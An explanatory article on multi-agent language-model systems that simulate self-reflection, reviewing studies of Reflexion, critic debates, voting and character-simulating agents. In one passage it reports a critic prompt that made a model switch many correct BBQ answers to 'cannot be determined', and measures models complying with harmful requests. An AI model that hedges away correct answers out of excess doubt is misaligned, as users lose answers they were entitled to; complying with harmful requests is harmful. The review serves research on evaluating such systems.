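# Multi-agent dialogue systems that simulate self-reflection, and their use in testing how model behaviour shifts

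## What a reflective multi-agent system is

A large language model, the kind of program that chatbots run on, continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. A *reflective multi-agent system* uses one or more of these models to write a conversation whose participants together represent one mind reflecting. One participant may propose an answer, another find fault with it and another choose between the versions. In other systems, the participants speak for the wishes, fears and moral doubts of one imagined person. Programmers call each participant an *agent* and the instructions that assign its part a *role prompt*.

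People build these systems for three purposes. Many want better answers. Reflexion, an early and influential design, divides a task among an actor, an evaluator and a component that writes advice for the next attempt. Others want to simulate a character with an inner life, and some of them use Freud's id, ego and superego as the agents. Still others want to help people think about themselves, as *InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did for young adults choosing between two careers. What counts as success depends on the purpose. An arithmetic system has to settle on one number, which anyone can check, while a system that voices a person's mixed feelings about a career may work best if the voices never agree.

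### Where the idea comes from

The idea that thinking is a kind of talk is much older than language models. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) studied young children who talk aloud to themselves as they work. He argued that children first learn to speak with other people, then talk to themselves to guide what they do, and later do this silently as inner speech. On this account, thinking something over is a form of conversation that people first learn with others.

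Sigmund Freud's model of the mind offers a different set of roles. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), the id seeks satisfaction, the superego upholds moral standards, and the ego deals with both and with the outside world. The theory of the dialogical self, which the Dutch psychologist Hubert Hermans has developed since the 1990s, does not fix the number of parts. A person has many "I-positions", and Jeon and colleagues give "I as dreamer" and "I as fearful" as examples. The positions respond to and change one another, and a person can also take a "meta-position" to look over them all.

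In computer science, Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as made up of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. Minsky also called these processes "agents". Du and colleagues used his terms to describe their method, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers over several rounds (recounted in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

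All of these theories resemble language-model systems only loosely. Minsky's agents are too simple to think, whereas each agent in a language-model system could answer the whole question by itself. Vygotsky, Freud and Hermans wrote about a person with one body and one continuous memory, and a set of separately prompted agents has neither. Builders can take from the theories a list of roles and a reason to hope that dialogue will help, but they need experiments to find out whether it does.

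### Models, agents and the loop between them

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, which takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a* without changing the model. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because ordinary software sends the earlier turns back to the model with each new question. The textbook calls this software the *harness*. In a multi-agent system, the harness holds all the messages, builds every prompt and determines which agent comes next.

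An agent therefore has three ingredients: a model, a role prompt, and the messages that the harness includes in its prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) formally defines an agent as a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*) of base model, role prompt and tools, such as a program that runs code. Messages come in through the links between agents, which specify who passes what to whom. Van Duijn and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent must act on the world and adapt to the result. Many agents in reflective systems only write messages, so the broader definition suits them better.

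The dialogue runs in a loop. At step *t*, the harness picks an agent, combines its role prompt with the part of the history that agent may see, and sends the result to the model. The harness adds the model's output, message *m<sub>t</sub>*, to the history, where it can become part of another agent's input. The loop repeats until a stopping rule applies. In the experiments of *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025), for example, the agents speak in a fixed order. Each receives worked examples, the question, every earlier agent's response and any feedback from the environment, and the loop ends after at most seven rounds.

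*Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents communicate, describes other arrangements, including flat and hierarchical ones. In a flat arrangement, such as a debate among equals, peers address one another directly. In a hierarchical one, some agents direct or evaluate the rest, so adding a judge who makes the final decision gives a debate a small hierarchy.

According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, the agents in most current multi-agent systems are the same model called under different role prompts. The paper also describes when a single running conversation, in which the harness changes only the role prompt at each turn, would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities as separate agents. It proves this for systems where tools always return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next speaker depends only on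 the visible history and the tools' outputs, and the model picks its words by a fixed rule or with shared random numbers. Under these conditions, both set-ups give the model the same text at every step, so each message has the same probabilities, and so does the whole transcript.

The argument also assumes that all the roles read the same history. If the critic must not read something the actor has read, the harness has to hide it at the critic's turn, which in effect splits the single conversation into two again. So when one model plays every part, the text in their prompts separates the agents, and a system can have more agents than minds, or even models.

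### A short exchange

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) quote a well-known trick question as a typical item from a psychological test: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents. The following exchange about this question is invented, and a current model would almost certainly answer it correctly right away because the puzzle is so famous.

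Suppose one model plays an actor, a critic and a judge. The question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The actor has a role prompt to answer with reasons, and writes that the ball costs 10 cents because $1.10 minus $1.00 is 10 cents. The critic has a role prompt to find the weakest step in the answer, and writes that a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20, which is too much. The harness then calls the actor again with this objection. The actor sets the price of the ball at *x*, solves *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, and gets 5 cents. The judge receives both answers, checks each against the two facts in the question and picks 5 cents.

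| Call | Text in the prompt | Text the harness leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, first time | Actor's role prompt, question | The other role prompts |
| Critic | Critic's role prompt, question, first answer | Actor's role prompt |
| Actor, second time | Actor's role prompt, question, first answer, objection | Critic's role prompt |
| Judge | Judge's role prompt, question, both answers | The objection, and which answer came first |

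The actor has access to its first answer only through the prompt, under whatever label the harness gives it, so the harness could insert an answer from another source and label it the actor's own. The designer also chooses what goes in the judge's prompt. If it includes the critic's objection, the judge might agree with the critic without doing the sum itself.

After the critic objects, a researcher can also ask the actor for its answer in a separate call, outside the dialogue, and hide the reply from the other agents. This reply is a *private answer*. If the actor writes 5 cents in the dialogue but still gives 10 cents in private, the public change was not a correction.

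### Three things called reflection

Writers on language models use "reflection", "introspection" and "metacognition" (thinking about one's own thinking) almost interchangeably. *ScRPO* (2025), a paper on training models to correct their errors, gives "self-reflection" and "introspection" as other names for self-correction. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition and observed that the word often means only reviewing an output and changing it. Psychologists use the word more strictly, to mean that a person monitors their own thinking, for instance by sensing that an answer may be wrong, and uses that to control what they do next. These terms cover three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

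*Revision* is the weakest. The prompt for a new answer includes some text about an earlier one, as in the actor's second call. Revision can raise a score without any diagnosis of what went wrong. Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models, all released by mid-2025, to invent or find new trick questions of the bat-and-ball kind. Three *judge models*, language models that score other models' output, checked the results. The harness then gave each model a list of its failed items, had it explain the failures and write advice for itself, and called it again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. But the scoring kept every item that had passed the first time, so the share could not fall, and 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same rule as before. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having another try. The judge models agreed only moderately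 with human raters (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

*Voicing perspectives* means writing about one matter from several points of view. It doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake, since an ambitious voice and a fearful one can both have a reasonable view of the same job offer. The voices should differ in substance, not only in tone. Success shows that a model can write from different viewpoints on request, but not whether any of them is the model's own.

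*Introspection*, in the strict sense, is a report about an internal state that is caused at least partly by that state, and not only by the prompt or by what people have written about such states. A model's internal states are its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the judge adds that it is 90% sure, the phrase may depend on activations that track whether the answer is right, or it may simply be what judges in the training text tend to write. Because the wording would be the same in both cases, researchers test for introspection by *steering* the model (adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes) and checking whether the report changes to match. The same doubt applies to a *reasoning trace*, the text that many recent models write before their final answer, because it is also output, even though it reads like inner speech.

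Van Duijn and colleagues note that the literature speaks of self-reflection whenever a harness calls one model in several roles. They consider the term somewhat anthropomorphic and leave open whether it fits the model or the harness. The division of work is fairly clear in the bat-and-ball exchange, where the model did the arithmetic and the harness sent the work back for a second look.

### What counts as a shift in behaviour

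Researchers also use reflective systems to test what changes a model's behaviour, by altering one role prompt or the order of speakers and comparing the answers. A single changed answer means little, because a model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 10 cents on one run and 5 cents on the next. A *behavioural shift* is a change in the distribution of outputs between two conditions that is larger than repeated sampling alone produces. If the actor gets the puzzle right in 70 of 100 runs without a critic and 90 of 100 with one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a rise from 70 to 74 could easily be.

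Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, put the idea in a form that a statistician can test. Take a model *M* and a scoring function *B* that gives each output a number from 0 to 1, for toxicity, say, or correctness. Over many prompts the scores form a distribution, *P<sub>M</sub>*. A second model *M′* has its own distribution, and the test asks whether

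*D*(*P<sub>M</sub>*, *P<sub>M′</sub>*) > *ε*,

where *D* measures the distance between the distributions and *ε* is the amount of change the researcher is willing to ignore. The researcher also fixes in advance how often the test may raise a false alarm. As a check, Richter and colleagues compared a model with itself, changing only the random numbers behind its word choices, and the test reported a shift less than 5% of the time.

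They mainly used the test to compare a model before and after further training. In a study of dialogue, *M* and *M′* could be the same model under two conditions, for instance with and without a critic. The formula allows this, but they did not try it with agents in conversation.

*Conformity* is a shift in an agent's answer towards the other agents' answers, whether or not those are right. *Role drift* is the gradual loss of an assigned role during a conversation, as when a critic starts to agree with everything. The choice of *B* determines which shifts a study can detect, and it matters most when a failure leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a model that criticises its own work may repeat its first error with new justifications, a tendency that Liang and colleagues called *degeneration of thought*. A correctness score would not change in that case, but a score for expressed confidence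 might. In 2024, Liang and colleagues proposed to remedy this by having a different agent raise the objections.

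## Splitting self-correction among an actor, critics and a judge

If a language model fails at a task and is simply called again, it has no record of the first attempt and may make the same mistake. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a note about each failure and added the notes to the prompt for the next attempt. In later designs, a group of critics and a judge write the note instead. Scores rose in both cases, but it is much less clear that the reflection, or the division into roles, caused the rise.

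### The Reflexion loop

Besides its actor, its evaluator and the component that writes advice, which Shinn and colleagues call the *self-reflector*, Reflexion has a memory that holds the advice. The loop runs like this:

1. The memory starts empty, and the attempt number *t* starts at 0.
2. The actor attempts the task with the memory in its prompt. Its reasoning, its actions and their results form a trajectory, *τ<sub>t</sub>*.
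3. The evaluator *M<sub>e</sub>* computes a score, *r<sub>t</sub>* = *M<sub>e</sub>*(*τ<sub>t</sub>*), which is often just pass or fail.
4. If the attempt passes, or the attempts run out, the loop ends.
5. Otherwise the self-reflector reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes a reflection on what went wrong.
6. The harness adds the reflection to the memory, keeps only the latest few (usually one to three), increases *t* by one and returns to step 2.

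The model's weights never change, so anything it "learns" is stored as text in its memory. In one example, the actor plays a text-based household game and has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It takes the mug from the first desk, goes to a second desk and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. The reflection includes the lamp's actual location, on the first desk, and advice to go there first. The actor succeeds on its next attempt.

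The evaluator differed from task to task. In the household game, a fixed rule flagged an attempt as stuck if the actor kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. For programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its code against them. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the actor's answer with the correct one.

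Shinn and colleagues reported large gains. The actor completed 130 of 134 household tasks, and GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 80% without it. On 100 HotPotQA questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 26 to 38 and GPT-4's from 39 to 51. For these questions the actor used ReAct, a prompting style in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia.

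They also tested what the reflection added. Retrying with no memory of the failure solved none of the HotPotQA questions that the actor had failed the first time. In a version where the actor received the relevant passages, adding a reflection raised the score 8 points more than showing it only its last attempt. But the method made no visible progress in a simulated online shop, and it left a small open model's HumanEval score unchanged at 26%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77% because the model's own tests were unreliable. The loop stops when a program passes those tests, and about 16% of the programs that passed on MBPP were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

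### Degeneration of thought

A reflection can only help if it contains something the failed attempt lacked. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that it often doesn't. They described a problem called degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in a solution produces no new ideas through further reflection, even if the solution is wrong. This probably happens partly because the reflection prompt contains the faulty reasoning, and language models tend to continue a text in the direction it is already going. Liang and colleagues had agents argue "tit for tat" under a judge, and found that the method worked well only with a modest level of disagreement and a judge that could end the debate early.

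For *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Reflexion, logged every attempt and reported two recurring failures. In the first, which they call confirmation bias, the reflection restated the wrong reasoning, supported it with more bad logic, or made only superficial changes. In the second, mode collapse, successive attempts at a programming problem repeated the same faulty loop, indexing mistake or off-by-one error. They attribute both failures to having the same model act, evaluate and reflect. They describe the failures as frequent but do not count them.

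One of their examples shows a different kind of failure. The task was to write a function called "double_the_difference", which, despite its name, should add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the reflection introduced a new but incorrect idea, that the function should double the difference between the elements, and the actor rewrote the program to do that. More varied critics might prevent such mistakes, but they could also produce more of them.

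### Four critics and a judge

Multi-Agent Reflexion, the design that Ozer and colleagues proposed in response, keeps Reflexion's actor, evaluator and memory. It replaces the self-reflector with a debate. A HotPotQA question goes through these steps:

1. The actor attempts the question.
2. The evaluator compares the answer with the correct one. If they match, the loop ends.
3. The judge passes the actor's failed reasoning to four critics and asks each to diagnose the failure.
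4. The critics say whether they agree with one another's diagnoses, and refine their own.
5. If they have not reached a consensus, they debate for another round, up to a maximum of two.
6. The judge condenses the debate into one "consensus reflection" with specific advice.
7. The harness puts this in the actor's memory, and the actor tries again, for up to five attempts in all.

Every role uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the critics differ only in their role prompts. Ozer and colleagues placed them on three axes: how much textual evidence a critic requires, how actively it searches for other explanations, and how strictly it checks the answer against the wording of the task.

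| Critic | Demand for evidence | Search for alternatives | Strictness | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | High | Low | Medium | Check that each claim has support |
| Logician | High | Low | High | Accept only an exact match to what the question asks |
| Skeptic | Low | High | Medium | Question every assumption |
| Creative | Low | High | Not given | Look for trick questions and unusual readings |

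The critics in the table vary less than three axes allow. Those that demand a lot of evidence search little for alternatives, and vice versa, so the four form two pairs of similar critics. Ozer and colleagues did not run the system with four copies of a single critic, a comparison that would have shown whether the differences between the critics matter.

The debate adds many model calls after each failure. Reflexion uses one call to write the reflection. The debate uses four calls for the diagnoses, four more for a round of replies, and at least one for the judge, which makes at least nine. A second round brings the total to at least 13. A question that the actor fails five times goes through four debates, or about 36 to 52 calls, where Reflexion needs four. In both systems, the actor may also take up to six steps per attempt, which adds up to 30 calls if each step takes one. Ozer and colleagues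 put the actual number at 300 to 400 calls per task, about three times that of Reflexion. The ratio is roughly what these steps suggest, but the total is several times higher than this count, so their program presumably makes calls that the description leaves out.

On HotPotQA, the plain ReAct actor got 32 of the 100 questions right, Reflexion 44 and Multi-Agent Reflexion 47. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 67.1% of the problems by itself, 76.4% with Reflexion and 82.6% with Multi-Agent Reflexion, slightly above the 81.7% that GPT-4 reached in a single attempt.

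### What a gain of three questions can bear

The gain from 44 to 47 is three questions. In the best case for the critics, they solved three questions that Reflexion had missed and lost none that it had solved. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, all three differences would favour the same method one time in four. Scores also vary considerably between experiments. Shinn and colleagues got 38 with Reflexion and GPT-3.5 Turbo on this set of questions, while Ozer and colleagues got 44 with a model of the same name. That difference of six is twice the gain credited to the critics, although OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had already left HotPotQA out of one analysis because 100 questions may be too few for meaningful statistics.

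The gain on HumanEval is larger, at 6.2 points or about ten problems, but the comparison may not be fair. Ozer and colleagues say they allowed Reflexion two attempts per problem, the original and one retry, but allowed Multi-Agent Reflexion three. Some of the gain could come from the extra attempt, and they give no score for Reflexion with three attempts.

Ozer and colleagues suspect that HotPotQA understates the benefit, because exact matching rejects good answers. When asked what kind of magazines *Woman's Era* and *Naj* are, the actor answered "women's interest magazines" five times and was marked wrong each time, because the official answer is "fortnightly women interest magazine". The complaint is fair, but exact matching also lowers the scores of ReAct and Reflexion, so it doesn't show that the critics' lead should be larger.

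Another of the paper's examples is more damaging to the method. The actor had to name a brewery headquartered in Escondido, California. It answered "Stone Brewing Co", but the evaluator reported a failure because the official answer was "Stone Brewing". By the fifth attempt, the actor was searching for lists of breweries in Escondido, and it ran out of steps without answering. The critics had been told that a correct answer was wrong, and their debates led the actor away from it.

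### The right answer inside the loop

In both versions of the loop, reflection on a HotPotQA question starts only after an evaluator that has the correct answer reports a failure. The critics therefore never have to decide whether an answer is wrong. The loop ends when the evaluator recognises a correct answer, so the critics cannot persuade the actor to change it.

A little algebra shows how much this protects the score. Let *a* be the share of questions that the actor gets right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that a second attempt fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. If the actor reconsiders everything, its new score is

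*a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

If an evaluator with the correct answers stops revision once an answer is right, the last term disappears, and the score cannot fall however bad the advice is. Without such an evaluator, revision raises the score only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), a threshold that rises with the model's accuracy. A model that is right 76% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95.5%, the required ratio is about 21.

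Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without access to the correct answers. They asked a model for an answer, told it to review the answer for problems, and then had it answer again, for up to two rounds. When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When GPT-4 had to reconsider every answer without that help, it fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the correct answers and fell to 74.7% without them. All four models tested without the correct answers lost accuracy on both of the larger benchmarks.

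Some of the heaviest losses were on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. The wording of the request may have contributed. The example that Huang and colleagues print is an instruction to find problems with the answer, which assumes that there are some. GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K when it was asked more neutrally to verify whether its answer was correct. But with the same neutral wording, Llama 2, an older open model, fell from 64% to 24% on the common-sense questions in one round. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

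A comparison can be unfair because of the instructions as well as the number of calls. Huang and colleagues also found a case where self-correction seemed to work only because the first prompt was poor. The task, from an earlier paper on self-correction, was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-correction had raised coverage from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added that request, a single call covered 82%, and self-correction then lowered this to 75%.

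Outside feedback doesn't have to include the correct answer. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion with different components removed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. With tests but no reflections it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. The model wrote the tests itself, but running the code determined whether the program passed them. Reflection did seem to help in this experiment, provided there was a real failure to reflect on, though each 8-point difference is only four problems.

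### Which reflections helped

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, compared several kinds of reflection directly. They gave nine models, all from 2022 to 2024, the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law. For each wrong answer, the model read the correct answer and wrote a reflection. The researchers then blacked out the answers in the text and had the model try again with the reflection in its prompt. These are the results for GPT-4, which got 78.6% at first and so had 214 wrong answers to repair:

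| What the second prompt added | Final score | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Only the news that the first answer was wrong | 82.7% | 41 |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% | 46 |
| General advice | 84.0% | 54 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 84.9% | 63 |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 90 |
| A worked solution, answer blacked out | 92.5% | 139 |
| All of the above kinds of reflection | 93.2% | 146 |
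| The same, with the answers left visible | 97.1% | 185 |

Reflections worked better the more they revealed about the solution. Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions indirectly leak information about the correct answer. General advice, which is closer to what Reflexion stores, repaired only 13 more answers than telling the model just that it had failed. Even the 41 repairs in the top row could have come from guessing rather than diagnosis, since they are 19% of the errors and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

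The richer text also helped some models much more than others. Claude 3 Opus rose from 84.9% when told only that its answer was wrong to 94.7% with all the reflections, but Gemini 1.5 Pro only went from 81.3% to 81.5%. As in Reflexion, the models retried only the questions they had failed, so no score could fall. The experiment shows that a model can use a good hint about a known mistake, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can find the mistake by itself.

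### One model that switches roles

A system can also have a critic without a separate evaluator to decide when to use it. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) told a model to draft an answer as a helpful assistant and then, in the same output, to review the draft as a critical evaluator and give a final answer. They tested six models with four versions of this critic. Three worked from legal, ethical or psychological principles, and the fourth had only a general instruction to reflect. The critic reviewed right and wrong drafts alike, so it could make a right answer worse.

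With the psychological evaluator, which looks for overconfidence and bias, Google's Gemma 3 27B gained 6.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lost 6.1 points on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. On BBQ, the revisions corrected 59 wrong answers and spoiled 126 right ones, 122 of which the model changed to "cannot be determined". That reply is right for many BBQ questions, but the text gives a clear answer to many others, and the evaluator's feedback cast too much doubt on those answers. The plain instruction to reflect changed Gemma's BBQ score by less than a tenth of a point. It raised the scores of Meta's two Llama 4 models by between 1.6 and 3.1 points on each test, often as much as the more elaborate evaluators did.

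Li-Chen and colleagues illustrate a successful correction with a question about the most recent US president never to be *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. The assistant answers Gerald Ford. The evaluator objects that Ford received the title in 1974, and changes the answer to Donald Trump. But Ford never received it, and Trump did in 2016, so the evaluator made a false claim and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The scores do not depend on this one example, but it shows that a bad correction can look convincing even to the people who built the system.

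The more elaborate evaluators helped most against harmful requests. With only the general instruction, DeepSeek-V3 complied with 25.5% of them in its final answers. With the ethical evaluator, this fell to 9.1%. The drop from draft to final answer with the ethical evaluator, from 73% to 9%, overstates the benefit, because drafts under the general instruction complied only 32% of the time. One prompt contains both roles, so the model writes its draft with the evaluator's instructions already in its context, and here that seems to have made the draft less careful. A harness that keeps the critic's instructions out of the actor's prompt would prevent this.

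### Debate against a vote

If the extra calls produce the gain, a simpler way of using them should work as well. The usual comparison is with *self-consistency*, in which the harness sends the model the same question in several separate calls and takes the most common answer. No agent reads another's work. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

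| Answers generated per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helped. But a second round of debate did not improve the score, while adding three more answers to the vote raised it by almost three points. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is another way of combining several answers, and a less efficient one than voting.

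Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, extended the comparison to seven benchmarks and two newer open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took a vote among five agents before any debate, and compared it with votes after two, three and five rounds. The plain vote used five answers and two rounds of debate used 15, which gave debate an advantage. The plain vote still had the best average for both models, with 76.9% for Qwen, against 73.8% for the best debate, and 72.4% for Llama, against 69.9%.

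Qwen's average depends heavily on one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the same five agents scored 76% after two rounds of debate. Without that benchmark, the vote and the best debate both average about 73%. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead. Debate did better on some tasks. On medical questions, for example, it beat the vote by one to two points for Qwen. With a larger Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, the vote and the best debates scored nearly the same on the two benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

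#### Why identical agents may gain nothing by talking

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent each agent as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it can see, including its own.

Suppose an agent's urn contains *S* balls, of which a share *p* stands for the right answer. It then reads *n* answers, which on average are also right with probability *p*. It can expect to add *np* balls of the right colour, so the expected new share is

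(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and on average the two balance out. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*. Voting, however, can raise accuracy. If five agents independently answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time.

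Debate can even make the vote a little worse. Suppose each of the five urns starts with six right balls and four wrong ones, and every agent reads all five answers. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority vote is right only 67.5% of the time. Because the agents all read the same five answers, a bad set of answers makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

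The proof assumes that the other agents are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent that reads them. This holds for copies of one model with the same prompt that all read one another, but not for a weak agent reading a strong one. More importantly, the proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons. In the bat-and-ball exchange, the critic objected that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20. Anyone can check that sum, and a correct check should outweigh four bare answers of "10 cents", but the urn model cannot represent this. Reflective systems are meant to give good reasons more weight than bad ones, and the theorem describes what happens when they fail to do so.

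Whether real agents behave like urns therefore has to be tested. Choi and colleagues plotted the agents' average accuracy over the rounds and describe the lines as essentially flat. That fits the theory, but their arithmetic results suggest that debate can lower accuracy. One Qwen agent scored 81% by itself, and the vote after three rounds scored 67%. If at least three of the five agents were wrong on a third of the questions, their average accuracy was at most about 80%, and probably well below that. On this task, reading one another's answers seems to have made the agents less accurate. The argument for voting also holds only when the right answer is the agents' most likely one. Otherwise a vote makes the common mistake more certain, and a good critic would be most useful in those cases.

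Choi and colleagues then changed the debate to keep correct answers from being lost. In one version, an agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's score on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. Like the evaluator in Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments, this version relies on knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

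These results count against debate among copies of one model more than against Multi-Agent Reflexion, whose critics diagnose a known failure and do not vote on the answer. Ozer and colleagues did not run the fair control, which would give plain retries the same number of calls, stop them with the same evaluator, and tell the actor each time that its last answer was wrong. The result is hard to predict, because Shinn and colleagues found that retries without any memory did not help on HotPotQA, but Renze and Guven's models gained from being told of a failure. All the models in these comparisons also lack the long reasoning traces in which many recent models check their work before answering. Models that check their work this way may gain less from both a critic and a vote.

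### Different roles and different models

The case for separate roles is stronger where the agents know or do different things. Choi and colleagues prompted the five Qwen agents to take different professions. With a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist, a programmer and a general assistant, debate reached at most 89.0% on GSM8K, while a vote reached 93.7%. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored higher with debate than with a vote, 84.2% against 82.4%. But debate had also done slightly better than a vote on these questions when the agents had no professions, so the professions may not be the reason.

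In *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*, Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2026) had each agent check a different aspect of the reply. One agent corrected facts, another fitted the reply to what was known about the user, and a third checked that the reply followed from the conversation. A planner chose which of them to call and in what order. In the main experiments, most agents used Claude 3 Sonnet, but the fact-correcting agent used the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

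On FoCus, a set of conversations that need both facts and knowledge of the user, unrefined replies scored 56.7. A single agent that criticised its own replies on ten aspects scored 47.1, and a general debate scored 54.8. Specialised agents that all used the older model scored 68.8, about 12 points above the unrefined replies, and using the newer model for facts added about 6 more, for 74.5. The division of labour helped less on PersonaChat, where the reply mainly has to suit the user. There, the specialised agents with the older model scored 60.2 and the single self-critic scored 58.4.

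The judge model's scores may be inflated, because the four qualities it measured, such as groundedness in facts and coherence, closely match the jobs of the specialised agents, and a system is likely to do well on a test that resembles its own instructions. Extra model calls do not explain the whole gain, however, since the planner used 4.4 agents per query on average and an ideal choice of agents scored higher with only 3.0.

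## Agents that play the parts of a mind

When agents act out a character's inner life, there is no correct answer against which to score the result or decide when to stop the loop. Researchers have relied on close reading, judge models and user interviews to find out whether the extra agents add anything.

### An ego with a private critic

In *The Drama Machine*, Magee, Arora and colleagues (2024) wanted to create artificial characters that change during a conversation. They found that chatbots tend to keep one manner throughout or drift towards a happy ending. They took the idea that people change through conflict with others and within themselves from Freud and from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a series of performances.

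Their system has four agents. The *Ego* is the character that others meet, the *User* talks to it, and a *Director* can set the scene. The *Superego*, which also stands in for Freud's id, follows the conversation but never speaks in it. It can influence the Ego in three ways:

1. It rewrites the Ego's role prompt in the light of the conversation so far.
2. It rewrites what the User says before the Ego receives it.
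3. It comments on a draft of the Ego's reply, which the Ego can then revise or leave as it is.

Rewriting the role prompt had less and less effect as the conversation went on, probably because the prompt made up a shrinking share of the text the model read. The other two methods could change a reply immediately.

In one of the two plays that Magee and colleagues staged, Sasha, the User, is a sympathetic interviewer who talks with Jenny, the Ego, for ten turns. Jenny is a fifty-year-old woman with a domineering father and a disappointing career. Without a Superego, she starts bitter, recalling how her mother scrubbed the floors while her father berated her, and gradually becomes an enthusiastic author. In a closing autobiographical note, she is grateful for the chance to share her story. Magee and colleagues ran this version several times and often got a similar ending.

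They then added a Superego named Cleo. Sasha asks for any childhood memory, happy, sad or ordinary. Cleo rewrites this as a question about Jenny's father and his ideas of how a girl should behave, and Jenny describes her father's fury over a bright pink sweater. Later, Sasha changes the subject to Jenny's lemon bars and asks what inspired her to start baking. In Cleo's version, Sasha is only pretending to back off while she looks for weaknesses to exploit. Jenny refuses to discuss her baking and says the conversation is over. Sasha leaves politely, but Jenny keeps denouncing her to an imaginary audience and calls herself a fortress in her closing note.

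Much of this striking contrast comes from text that Magee and colleagues wrote. Cleo's role prompt includes instructions to be suspicious of harmless-looking questions, to rewrite them so that their hidden intention shows, and to keep Sasha from understanding Jenny. The harness replaced a kind question with a hostile one, and Jenny answered the hostile one without having concluded for herself that Sasha's kindness was a trick.

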